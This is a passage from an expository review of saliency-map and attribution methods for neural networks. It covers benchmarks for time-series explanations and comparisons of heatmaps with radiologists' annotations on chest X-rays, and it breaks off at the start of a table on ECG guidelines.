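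### Small changes that redraw the map

A map can also change a great deal while the network and its prediction stay the same. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), who manipulated explanations by making nearly imperceptible changes to images.

The spike detector has this weakness. For the signal (0.50, 0.50, 0.49), unit A's sum is 0.01, the scores are −1.46 for "spike" and 1.48 for "no spike", and the gradient of the "spike" score is (−4, 5, −4). If the middle sample falls to 0.49, unit A's sum drops just below zero and the unit switches off. The scores become −1.48 and 1.48, so the prediction is practically unchanged, but the gradient becomes (−1, −1, −1). A display that had one red cell between two blue ones now has three blue cells of equal strength.

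Both maps are faithful, since each gives the exact slope at its own input. But a map for one image may not hold for another image that looks identical. A deep network has many units that can switch on or off in this way, so an attacker has many opportunities to change a map without changing the prediction.

The sudden jumps come from the sharp corner where the nonlinear step goes from zero to a straight line. Replacing the corner with a smooth curve makes the gradient change gradually. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that this also made attributions better at predicting how the output responds to changes in the input. But if developers use the smooth curve only when computing the map, the map describes the smoothed network rather than the one that made the prediction.

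## Heatmaps over time series

Most of the evidence on whether saliency maps are faithful comes from photographs. In a time series, successive readings depend on each other, which is called autocorrelation. For example, a patient's temperature at ten o'clock is usually close to the temperature at nine. When two readings carry nearly the same information, it is hard to say which one a network used, and removing only one may not change the network's output. A table of readings also has time on one axis and variables on the other, whereas both axes of a photograph measure distance.

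### Each time point as a pixel

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues, 2019) applied image explanation methods to time series by treating each time point as a separate feature. The method gives each reading an attribution score, and the software draws the scores as colours along the line plot. The method doesn't use the order of the readings. If someone stored them in a different order and rearranged the network's connections to match, each reading's gradient score would stay the same.

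To test the maps, the researchers altered the readings with the highest attributions (roughly the top tenth) and measured the loss of accuracy. They then altered the same number of randomly chosen readings for comparison. They didn't want to rely on zeros alone, because a zero in sensor data can itself be a sign of a fault. They therefore also subtracted readings from the maximum ("inverse"), reversed a short stretch starting at the marked reading ("swap"), or flattened that stretch to its mean. These are the average losses for a small convolutional network on ten datasets, where a higher number is better:

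| Map | Zero | Inverse | Swap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| LRP | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Random order | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

(LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for many variations on one input.) Inverting random readings did as much damage as inverting those the best maps picked out, so that version of the test is almost useless for judging the maps. Reversing or flattening a stretch of the series clearly separates most maps from a random order, probably because this disturbs the series' shape without inserting extreme values.

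Schlegel and colleagues conclude that SHAP works for all the networks they tried, while the performance of other methods depends on the architecture. In larger networks with skip connections, for instance, zeroing the readings that the gradient ranked highest reduced accuracy less than zeroing random ones (0.06 against 0.13). In a recurrent network, altering the readings that DeepLIFT picked out did not reduce accuracy in any of the four tests, which looks more like a software failure than a finding about the method. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020), extends the test to seven kinds of change and warns that setting a reading to zero can even help a model classify the series.

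The researchers found their own heatmaps hard to interpret and called for a more abstract display. Kovalerchuk and colleagues went further and classified many of the usual displays for time series models as quasi-explanations. An engineer might say that a bearing is failing because its vibration doubled after noon, but a heatmap over the same recording shows only the time and an attribution.

### The right hour and the wrong variable

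When a time series has several variables, a heatmap has to highlight both the right time and the right variable. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested this on synthetic data, where they knew which readings contained information about the class.

Each series was a table of readings from 50 variables at 50 time steps. The researchers generated the background with seven random processes, from pure noise to waves and autocorrelated series. They then added 1 to every reading in a chosen region for one class, or subtracted 1 for the other. Combining the seven processes with ten layouts of the region gave 70 datasets. In some layouts, the region was a box covering more than 35% of the table. In others it covered less than 5%, either a few variables over most of the series or most variables for a short time. The region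 could stay in place or move from one series to the next, and in two layouts the class depended on its position instead of its values. The researchers also used images of handwritten digits, treating one side of the image as time.

They trained two kinds of LSTM, a temporal convolutional network (TCN, a convolutional network for long series) and a transformer. They compared ten saliency methods:

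- the gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad
- DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over many baselines
- occlusion, ablation and permutation, which replace readings with a baseline value or with values from other series
- Shapley values estimated from random orderings

The main results cover only networks with an accuracy above 95%.

For each map, the software marked the highest-scoring readings until they held a given percentage of the total saliency. It replaced the marked readings with fresh draws from the same random process, which avoids off-distribution inputs but is possible only with synthetic data. Besides the loss of accuracy, the researchers measured:

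precision = saliency of marked informative readings / saliency of all marked readings

recall = saliency of marked informative readings / saliency of all informative readings

Suppose that only the heart rates at ten and eleven o'clock are informative. A map marks three readings at ten o'clock, with scores of 5 for heart rate, 4 for temperature and 3 for oxygen saturation. It leaves the heart rate at eleven unmarked, with a score of 1. Weighted by score, the map's precision is 5/12, or 42%, and its recall is 5/6, or 83%. If we count only whether the marked times are correct, precision is 100%, because every marked reading is from an hour with an informative reading.

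In the experiment, many methods found the right time steps but highlighted nearly all the variables at those steps, whether or not they were informative. The network's architecture affected the maps' precision and recall more than the choice of method did, and no method was clearly best. With an LSTM, removing the readings that a map ranked highest usually reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones.

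Ismail and colleagues also found that a steep loss of accuracy did not reliably indicate a good map. In most cases, the methods with the steepest loss had the lowest precision and recall. This is a problem for perturbation tests on real data, where researchers can often measure only the loss of accuracy.

A heatmap with low recall may still be faithful, because a network can classify a series correctly from part of the box. On autocorrelated data, a map with low precision may be faithful too. In one of the seven processes, each reading is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The readings then have a standard deviation of about 2.3, which easily hides an added 1. A good network can subtract 0.9 times the last reading before the box from the first reading inside it, leaving noise with a standard deviation of only 1. A faithful map would then highlight a reading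 outside the box, which would lower its precision. However, this can't explain the failures on pure noise, where the readings are independent, and most of the published examples use pure noise.

Two further experiments suggest that the problem comes from mixing time with variables. When the researchers treated the whole table as an image and trained an ordinary convolutional network on it, the maps highlighted the right readings. In the other experiment, they turned each digit into a single variable with 784 steps, two variables with 392 steps, or 28 variables with 28 steps. The TCN's maps were readable for the single variable and harder to interpret for the two versions with multiple variables.

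They don't recommend turning every series into an image, which can reduce accuracy, and they don't establish the exact mechanism. One possible cause is that recurrent networks and TCNs apply the same weights to the variables at every step, so when a step matters, all of its variables receive some importance.

### Rescaling a map in two steps

Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy called temporal saliency rescaling, which works with any saliency method. It starts by computing an ordinary map R of the series X. For each time step t, it sets all the variables at that step to zero, computes a new map and adds up the changes over the whole table:

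time score of t = Σ |R(X) − R(X with step t set to zero)|

For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, the software then sets one variable at a time to zero and measures the change in the same way:

variable score of i at t = Σ |R(X) − R(X with variable i at step t set to zero)|

The final attribution is the product of the two scores, and steps below the threshold get zero.

Suppose a linear model's contributions at nine o'clock are 1 for heart rate and 1 for temperature, and those at ten o'clock are 4 and 1. If the map shows contributions relative to zero, blanking out nine o'clock changes the map by 2 and blanking out ten o'clock changes it by 5. Rescaling multiplies each contribution by the change for its hour, which gives 1 × 2 = 2 for both readings at nine, and 4 × 5 = 20 for heart rate and 1 × 5 = 5 for temperature at ten. The heart rate at ten now counts ten times as much as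 the heart rate at nine, up from four times, but it still counts four times as much as the temperature at ten. In a linear model, rescaling strengthens the contrast between hours but doesn't change the ratio between variables at the same hour, so any help in finding the right variable has to come from the way a nonlinear network combines them.

If R is the plain gradient, the rescaled map of a linear model is completely blank, because the gradient never changes. On deep networks it does change, and rescaling the gradient improved all the scores. These are results for a TCN, given as areas under the precision and recall curves:

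| Map | Precision, fixed box | Recall, fixed box | Precision, moving box | Recall, moving box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| Rescaled gradient | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

The improvement is consistent but starts from a low level. If the box covers more than 35% of the table, even a random map should have over a third of its saliency inside it. The rescaled gradient seems at best slightly better than chance on these two datasets, though areas under a curve are only roughly comparable with that share. The published example maps look much more convincing than these results.

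The method also takes a lot of computation. For a 50-by-50 table, rescaling every step requires about 2,550 additional maps, or 300 if only a tenth of the steps pass the threshold. A simpler variant blanks out each variable over the entire series and needs only 100. The published pseudocode is ambiguous because it describes blanking out a variable at one step, but its formula blanks out the variable at every step, which would make the full method almost the same as the simpler one.

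### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers have often built their own synthetic datasets for such tests. To standardise them, *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides a software package that builds each series from a background and a feature that differs between classes, such as a pulse or a burst of oscillation, and records where the feature is. The package then scores a map by how well it matches that location.

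How well a map appears to locate a feature depends on the score used. Suppose a map gives five readings the attributions 1, 6, 3, 0 and 10, and the feature covers the second and third. The feature contains 9/20, or 45%, of the total attribution. It also contains one of the two readings with the highest attributions, or 50%. The map fails a test based only on the reading with the highest attribution, because that reading is the fifth, which is outside the feature.

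Baer warns that a network may learn an unintended shortcut instead of the feature. This could happen in the package's own example, where one class has a positive pulse, the other has an oscillation that averages about zero, and the software standardises the data. If it standardises each series separately, subtracting the mean pushes the background below zero only in the class with the pulse. A network could then recognise the class from the background alone, and a faithful map would seem wrong because it would highlight the background instead of the pulse.

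Perturbation tests don't require a known location, but *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, 2025) reports that they give systematically different results for different classes. The toy spike detector shows one way this can happen. For the signal (0.2, 1.0, 0.4), replacing the middle sample with the signal's mean lowers the "spike" score from 2.6 to about 0.27 and raises the "no spike" score to 0.67, so the classification changes. For a flat signal of 0.4, which the network classifies as "no spike", replacing any sample with the mean changes nothing, so every map of that signal fails the test, however faithful it is. The average result over both classes would therefore depend on how many flat signals the dataset contained.

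Turbé and colleagues (2023) dealt with another problem, off-distribution inputs, by adding altered series to the training data, so that the network has already trained on such series before the test. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, describe this as an advantage over retraining after removal. But the results may not apply if the network people actually use was trained without the altered series.

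Wei and colleagues also object to relying on averages. They altered the 15% of readings that DeepSHAP ranked highest in a synthetic dataset, and the class score fell by an average of 0.66 on a normalised scale. In two of the series they show, the marked readings clustered on the wave that determined the class, and the score dropped sharply. In two others, the marked readings were scattered over the whole series, and the score hardly moved. A method that is right on average is little help to a doctor asking about one patient. However, a small drop doesn't prove that the map is wrong, because some series are so far from the boundary between classes that altering them barely changes the score.

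### Replacing a reading with a plausible one

Zeros are also a poor replacement when software computes a map. If a patient's heart rate is 85 at nine o'clock and 110 at eleven, a zero at ten would itself be a medical event. Designers of methods specifically for time series have therefore looked for better replacements.

Dynamask learns a mask with a value close to 0 or 1 for each reading. It replaces masked readings with a smoothed version of the same series, such as a moving average, and a penalty keeps the number of important readings small. FIT uses a second network, a generator, that has learned which values are likely given the others. To score a variable at a time step, FIT keeps that variable's new reading, fills in the other variables with generated values, and measures how much of the change in the model's prediction the new reading accounts for.

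Neither description comes from the methods' inventors. It comes from their competitors, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, and from a later preprint. Leung and colleagues object that FIT considers only the prediction at the *same* step, although a reading may take effect later. Their own method, WinIT, is for models that make a new prediction at every step. It defines the importance of variable S at time a for the prediction at a later time b as:

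I(S, a, b) = i(S from a to b) − i(S from a + 1 to b)

Here i is the change in the prediction when the generator replaces all the readings of S in that period. Suppose a spike at step 5 changes the prediction at step 7. Replacing steps 5 to 7 changes that prediction by 0.8, and replacing steps 6 and 7 changes it by 0, so step 5 gets a score of 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. Replacing steps 4 to 7 also changes it by 0.8, so step 4 gets 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Taking the difference avoids a problem with replacing only one reading, as simpler methods do. Because the readings are autocorrelated, the network might recover the replaced reading's information from the ones that follow. The software averages these scores over several later predictions to get one number for the heatmap.

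WinIT's generator predicts the missing readings from the values *before* them. It samples three possible continuations and averages the resulting predictions. The other variables keep their actual values, so a generated heart rate of 98 could appear beside a temperature of 38.2 that was recorded with a heart rate of 110. This is much more realistic than replacing the heart rate with zero, but the combined readings still don't quite match a real patient's.

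Because WinIT replaces readings with predictions, it measures importance relative to what was expected. If a heart rate has been 110 all night, the generator will predict about 110 for the next hour, and replacing the reading will change almost nothing. WinIT would assign importance to the hour when the heart rate rose and little to the hours when it stayed high, even if the model relied on all of them. This may suit a nurse watching for changes better than an engineer looking for every input that the model uses.

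Leung and colleagues compared the methods on three synthetic tasks. In "spike", the label changes when a spike occurs in one variable. In "delayed spike", it changes two steps later. In "state", the readings depend on a hidden condition that changes over time. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Spike | Delayed spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |
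| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |

FIT fails on the delayed spike because, as its critics argue, the spike has no effect on the prediction at its own time step. This task was designed to test for that weakness, so the failure is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. DeepLIFT, which isn't specific to time series, handles both spikes well but fails completely on the harder task. Dynamask's scores depend on how the software calculates the area, because its mask contains many identical values. On "state", a different calculation lowers its score from 0.278 to 0.038.

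### How much to remove in a test

Autocorrelation causes the same problem for the tests as for the maps. Leung and colleagues used a recurrent network to predict whether patients would die from hospital records of 28 measurements taken hourly over 48 hours. If a test blanks out one important reading, the next hour's reading may contain almost the same information. An earlier solution was to hold the variable at its previous value from the marked reading until the end of the record.

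This makes early readings look important. Marking hour 2 alters 47 readings of that variable, while marking hour 47 alters only two. A method that tends to highlight early hours will cause more damage than one that highlights late hours, even if it is no more faithful. Integrated gradients mostly highlighted late hours, possibly because gradients shrink as they pass back through many time steps.

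The researchers therefore tried two other versions. One stops altering the variable once its actual value has moved by more than a standard deviation, and the other also fixes the total number of altered readings. WinIT came first in all three versions. In the original version, removing the 50 readings it ranked highest for each patient lowered the network's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, by 0.099, compared with 0.082 for Dynamask and 0.020 for integrated gradients. But the order of the gradient methods and the older removal-based methods changed between versions. A ranking based only on the original version would partly reflect which methods tend to rank early hours highly.

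### One reading in two windows

Software often cuts a long recording into overlapping windows and classifies each one, so the same reading can get a different attribution in each window. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, simulated this with five datasets. They placed each series near the start, in the middle or at the end of a larger table filled with random noise, and trained networks on all the versions. The series was identical in every version, so they expected its readings to keep roughly the same order of importance.

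They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of readings that two maps put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.5 means that the maps agree on 75% of the pairs, and 0 is what chance would give. These are the values for integrated gradients:

| Dataset | LSTM | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power demand | 0.852 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
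| Wine | 0.918 | 0.052 | 0.107 |
| Italian power demand | 0.767 | 0.192 | 0.204 |
| Two-lead ECG | 0.954 | 0.129 | 0.315 |
| Mote strain (sensor data) | 0.950 | 0.055 | 0.291 |

The LSTM's maps look admirably consistent, but for a bad reason. They gave most of the importance to the last time steps wherever the series was. On the power demand data, with the series near the start, the highest-ranked readings covered only 16.5% of it. The series filled 15% of the table, so a random map would have done about as well. (The paper gives identical figures for series in the middle and at the end in every row, which looks like a copying error, so only the figures for the start seem safe to use.)

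The low values for the other networks are weaker evidence against their heatmaps than they seem. If all the readings in a series matter about equally, their ranking by importance is mostly noise, and two good heatmaps could easily rank them differently. In real recordings, a different window also gives the network different context, which can legitimately change a reading's importance. Still, someone who sees a heartbeat turn from red to blue while scrolling through a recording needs to know that the heartbeat itself hasn't changed.

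Balestra and colleagues also moved the series to a different column of the table, which should make no difference because the order of the variables is arbitrary. The maps again changed a lot for the TCN and the transformer. But this time the researchers trained separate networks on the original and rearranged data, so retraining could account for part of the change, as it did for Pazzani's two bird networks.

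### A map for every step of a forecast

A forecast may contain dozens of predicted values, each with its own explanation. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) puts all the explanations in one heatmap, with past readings (called lags) along one side and future steps along the other. A reader could see, for example, whether tomorrow's forecast depends on the last hour while next week's depends on the last month.

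Their method slides a window along the series and records the network's hidden activations for each position. It measures how far the activations move at each step, on the assumption that a large movement marks an informative moment. To score lag j for forecast step h, it adds up the movements m since then, with less weight on older ones:

score(j, h) = Σ mₐ exp(−a / sₕ), for a from 0 to j − 1

Here a counts the steps back from the present. A softmax then turns the scores for each forecast step into shares.

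The researchers tested the method on one forecasting network and four datasets. They replaced the highest-ranked lags with the dataset's mean. A forecast step passed if it changed substantially, and clearly more than when they replaced random or low-ranked lags. On weather data, 96.3% of the steps passed, compared with 64.8% for TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, and 48.5% for integrated gradients. On an epidemiological dataset, integrated gradients did better, with 76.1% against the method's 67.1%.

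These results don't show that the map reveals how each future step depends on the past. The formula depends on the forecast step h only through sₕ, which the researchers set to increase with h. The map will therefore show distant forecasts relying on a longer history for any network, even one that uses only the latest reading. The software also probably computes something different from the printed formula. The printed terms are never negative, so an older lag would always score at least as high as a more recent one, yet the published map is brightest for recent lags.

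The test also lacks an important comparison with a map that always highlights the latest readings, regardless of the network. Such a map might pass too, because most forecasts depend heavily on those readings. Li and colleagues instead compare their method with a random choice of lags. They call the results preliminary and leave tests with users for later. They reasonably count smoothness in favour of readability, but a preset exponential curve is bound to look smooth.

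### Two models that agree on all the data

Autocorrelation raises a more basic question about what a correct attribution would be. Suppose that the reading at ten o'clock is always exactly d times the reading at nine, so x₂ = d·x₁. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, compares two forecasting models:

P = b·x₂

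Q = b·x₂ + g·(x₂ − d·x₁)

The bracket in Q is zero for every real series, so both models always make the same forecast. With the invented values d = 2, b = 3 and g = 4, and the readings (1, 2), they compare as follows:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient | (0, 3) | (−8, 7) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0, 6) | (−8, 14) |
| Change if x₁ rises by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

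The maps are very different, although the models give the same output on every real series. Integrated gradients differ even though every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) fits the pattern x₂ = 2x₁. This is because each entry in the gradient measures the effect of changing one reading alone, which breaks the pattern. If both readings change together, as they would in real data, the effects combine to 0.6 for both models.

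The preprint argues that a correct method should give P and Q the same map. It proposes two conditions: models that agree on all realistic inputs must get identical attributions, and a reading must get zero if the forecast doesn't depend on it once the other readings are known. It concludes that x₁ should get zero for both models, because x₂ already determines the forecast. None of the four gradient-based methods it tested met this standard for Q, nor did four methods related to SHAP and LIME.

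The conclusion doesn't follow from the conditions. Once we know x₂, x₁ adds no information about the forecast, but we can calculate x₂ from x₁, so x₂ adds none once we know x₁. By the preprint's definition, the forecast therefore depends directly on neither reading, although it doubles when they double. The preprint's diagram still has an arrow from x₂ to the forecast.

A third model, R = 6·x₁, also forecasts 6 for the readings (1, 2) and agrees with P and Q on all the data. Under the condition about realistic inputs, R and P must therefore have the same heatmap, even though P never uses x₁ and R never uses x₂. Only P's formula shows that x₂ is the reading that matters in P, but the condition rules out using any part of the formula that makes no difference to real data.

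Even a little noise changes the answer. If x₂ is 2x₁ plus a small random amount, the readings no longer determine each other, so P depends directly on x₂ alone, R on x₁ alone, and Q on both. These answers are sensible, but they are the same however small the noise is. Real sensors always have some noise, so P and Q differ on real data, if only slightly, and Q's gradient correctly includes x₁.

### What the experiment adds

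The preprint also claims to prove that SHAP credits x₁ in model P when there is noise, because x₁ affects the forecast through x₂. Its own experiment contradicts this for KernelSHAP, one common version, which gave x₁ exactly 0.00. That result is correct, because replacing a reading the model doesn't use can't change the output. The argument does apply to the version of SHAP that fills in missing readings from the others, since that version can credit an input the model never uses.

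FIT, WinIT and Dynamask gave x₁ zero for both P and Q, which the preprint counts as correct. For a model that did use both readings, FIT and WinIT also gave x₁ zero, and Dynamask gave it 0.01. FIT and WinIT were therefore right in two of the three cases, the same two that a blank map would have got right. The preprint considers these methods the most promising starting point because their replacements are more realistic, and it may be right.

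Its larger proposal is to replace the heatmap with a table that has an entry for every combination of source variable, target variable and time. With three variables and four hours, the table has 36 numbers for each forecast step instead of 12. It could show that heart rate at nine affects the temperature forecast but not the oxygen forecast. Nobody has yet found a way to fill in the table that satisfies both conditions in general, which the preprint calls the central open problem. The preprint also acknowledges that people couldn't read the table directly.

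### Does behaviour on unseen inputs count?

The opposing view is that a model's response to inputs outside the data is part of the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argued that whether Shapley values should credit only the inputs a model uses, or also those that carry the same information, depends on the application.

Suppose the sensor fails at nine o'clock and records 0, while the reading at ten is 2 as usual. Model P still forecasts 6, but model Q forecasts 3 × 2 + 4 × (2 − 0) = 14. Anyone responsible for the equipment would want to know in advance that Q is sensitive to such a failure. Q's gradient of −8 for x₁ indicates this sensitivity, but a method that had to treat the two models alike could not reveal it.

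A physiologist who wanted to learn about patients would complain instead that the −8 seems to mean a lower reading at nine leads to a higher forecast, when in every real patient the readings and the forecast rise together. The gradient is faithful to Q, but it would be a mistake to read it as a medical finding.

When readings are nearly copies of each other, how credit is divided between them may not matter. The integrated gradients for x₁ and x₂ add up to 6 for each of P, Q and R, as long as the baseline also fits the pattern. A map that scored whole stretches of a series instead of single readings would lose some detail, but it would give the same result for all three models.

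## Agreement with experts and usefulness to them

The physiologist who objected to model Q's heatmap judged it by what she knew about patients, not by what Q computes. She was judging its plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what a person expects. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measures plausibility, under the name "alignment", separately from faithfulness.

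Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis on knee X-rays. Unknown to her, the network relies on a hospital tag printed on the images. A saliency map that put nearly all of its attribution on the tag would fail a test of agreement with a radiologist's outline of the knee joint. But if covering the tag changes the network's output and covering the joint does not, the map correctly shows what the network relies on. A map that highlighted the joint would pass the test and hide the network's reliance on the tag. The case is realistic, since the paper cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

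If a saliency map disagrees with an expert's annotation, the cause could therefore be the network, the saliency method or the annotation. The pet annotations in *Saliency-Bench*, for instance, mark the whole animal, so a network that recognised a breed by its ears would score poorly even if its map were perfectly faithful.

### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Most of the evidence on plausibility in medicine comes from chest X-rays. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on networks for two conditions. One was pneumonia, and the other was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung and the lung collapses. They treated each pixel of a map as a guess at whether that pixel lay inside the radiologists' outline or box, and computed the area under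 the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Picture | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the radiologists' annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the condition | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average annotation is the same picture for every patient, so it contains no information about the patient or the network. Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was significantly better than this picture. For two of the methods, maps of the pneumonia network agreed with radiologists better when the researchers replaced its trained weights with random ones.

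XRAI also failed their version of the reset test, because its maps remained too similar after they reset the whole network. The disputes over that test showed that failing it doesn't prove the maps are unfaithful. Still, XRAI agreed best with radiologists even though another method depended more clearly on what the network had learned.

The comparison in the last row is a little unfair to the saliency maps. The locating networks learned from radiologists' annotations, while the classifiers had only a yes-or-no label for each image. Arun and colleagues made the comparison because clinical researchers were using saliency maps to locate disease, and they recommend using a locating network for that. This is good advice, but a locating network's output can't explain why the classifier made its decision.

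Saporta and colleagues (2022) added a human benchmark. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), their CheXlocalize dataset contains outlines of ten findings on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, with 668 X-rays in the test set. Other radiologists marked the same test images for comparison. One measure, the hit rate, is how often the brightest point of a map, or the point a radiologist considers most representative, falls inside the outline.

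Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used this benchmark in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* for two networks they had trained on X-rays from another hospital. On 520 findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 0.381 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Radiologists reached 0.888.

The lower figure for the transformer may reflect Grad-CAM more than the network. On the transformer, Grad-CAM's maps agreed poorly with those of LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other. The hit rate also varied widely between findings. For DenseNet-121, it was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the training hospital but only 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi.

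### How much of the agreement is just position?

Everyone's heart is in roughly the same place, so a map can mark the location of an enlarged heart without containing any information about the patient. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much this matters by drawing a box around the brightest area of each map and comparing it with boxes of the same size in other positions, including the centre of the image. A box counts as correct if at least 10% of its area overlaps the radiologist's box, which is a lenient standard.

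By this standard, Grad-CAM was correct for 55% of the boxes, averaged over eight findings, but the best of its repositioned boxes reached 41%. Class activation mapping, an older method, was correct for 49%, and the best of its repositioned boxes reached 39%. For enlarged hearts, a repositioned box for this older method was correct every time. Each method reliably beat its repositioned boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the measure of overlap.

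Radiologists did better when Qiu put them through the same test on CheXlocalize, so the task is possible. They beat their own repositioned boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight testable findings. The range is wide partly because two groups of radiologists, given the same instructions, drew outlines of different sizes, with one group's typically covering 68% of the area of the other's. In the most favourable version of the test, they succeeded on seven of eight findings, but on only four after Qiu swapped the group that made the predictions with the group that provided the right answers.

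Qiu also made a map without using the classifier. A separate network, trained on X-rays without diagnoses, scored how unusual each patch of an image was compared with the same place on 1,000 other X-rays. This map was correct for 50% of the boxes under a slightly stricter measure of overlap, compared with 48% for class activation mapping and 53% for Grad-CAM. The tests were not precise enough to show that the three are equally good, and maps from two other separate networks did much worse. Still, a map made without the classifier can agree with radiologists about as well as maps meant to explain it.

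Multiplying this map by the classifier's own map raised the score to 60%. But Qiu, the preprint's only author, also covered patches of the image and measured the change in the classifier's output, and by this test the combined map was the least faithful of the three compared. This is unsurprising, since half of its information comes from another network. Qiu chose the details of the combined method using the same boxes used to test it, so the improvement in agreement may be somewhat exaggerated.

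Agreement with radiologists can therefore show that a map marks the disease, which is useful to someone looking for it, but not that the classifier used what the map highlights.

The same problem arises when we compare saliency maps with where radiologists look. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used eye-tracking data from five radiologists who each read the same 91 chest X-rays. The correlation between one radiologist's gaze and the average of the other four was 0.632. A plain outline of the lungs had a correlation of 0.637.

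They corrected for this by subtracting each picture's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays. The radiologists then scored 0.028 and the best version of Grad-CAM scored 0.029, so the researchers concluded that maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does. But both numbers are close to zero, so even the radiologists hardly agreed with each other on this measure. On a second corrected measure, where chance is 0.5, the radiologists scored higher, 0.558 to 0.529. The best version of Grad-CAM averaged the maps for all 14 labels, including conditions the patient didn't have, so it didn't explain any particular output.

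### Warning of errors at a new hospital

Hospitals could perhaps treat an implausible heatmap as a warning sign. If a network predicts pneumonia but the heatmap highlights the patient's shoulder, a radiologist has a reason to distrust the prediction. Chapagai and colleagues tested an automatic version of this check at the hospital that supplied the training images, at Stanford, and in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, so there were many errors to catch.

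They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of attribution inside the chest / share of the image that the chest occupies

If the chest occupies 60% of an image and contains 96% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.6. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 1. The researchers then asked how often a correct finding had a higher enrichment than a false alarm, and compared this with the network's own confidence, measured as the distance of its output from the threshold for reporting a finding. A result of 0.5 is chance:

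| Hospital | DenseNet-121, enrichment | DenseNet-121, confidence | ViT-B/16, enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 |

Enrichment was useful only for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, and even there confidence was more useful. Keeping the half of the network's findings with the highest enrichment lowered the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 50.3%, while keeping the more confident half lowered it to 42.1%.

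Combining the two signals did not help either. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the same level of confidence, so the combined formula counted concentration against a finding. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, and the formula did worse with the maps than without them. The mix of diseases probably caused much of this reversal, since enrichment was close to useless within most individual findings at both sites.

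The results are poor because the model needs strong evidence to raise a confident false alarm, and that evidence is usually in the chest, as it is for a correct finding. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's reported findings had a map less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map would be, so obviously wrong maps, such as one that highlights the shoulder, are rare.

Enrichment is a crude measure, though, because a map that highlights the wrong lung gets full credit even though a radiologist might notice the mistake. Chapagai and colleagues did not test radiologists, so their results are evidence against this automatic check more than against showing people the maps. Also, some of the "false alarms" at the training hospital were probably correct, because the software that extracted the labels there from written reports missed some findings.

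### Heatmaps scored against ECG guidelines

For ECGs, researchers can take their expectations from diagnostic guidelines instead of asking someone to annotate every recording. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, did this for four heart conditions. The guidelines specify both a part of the heartbeat and the channels, or leads, in which to examine it:

| Condition | Part of the heartbeat | Leads | Sign |
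|---|---|---|---|
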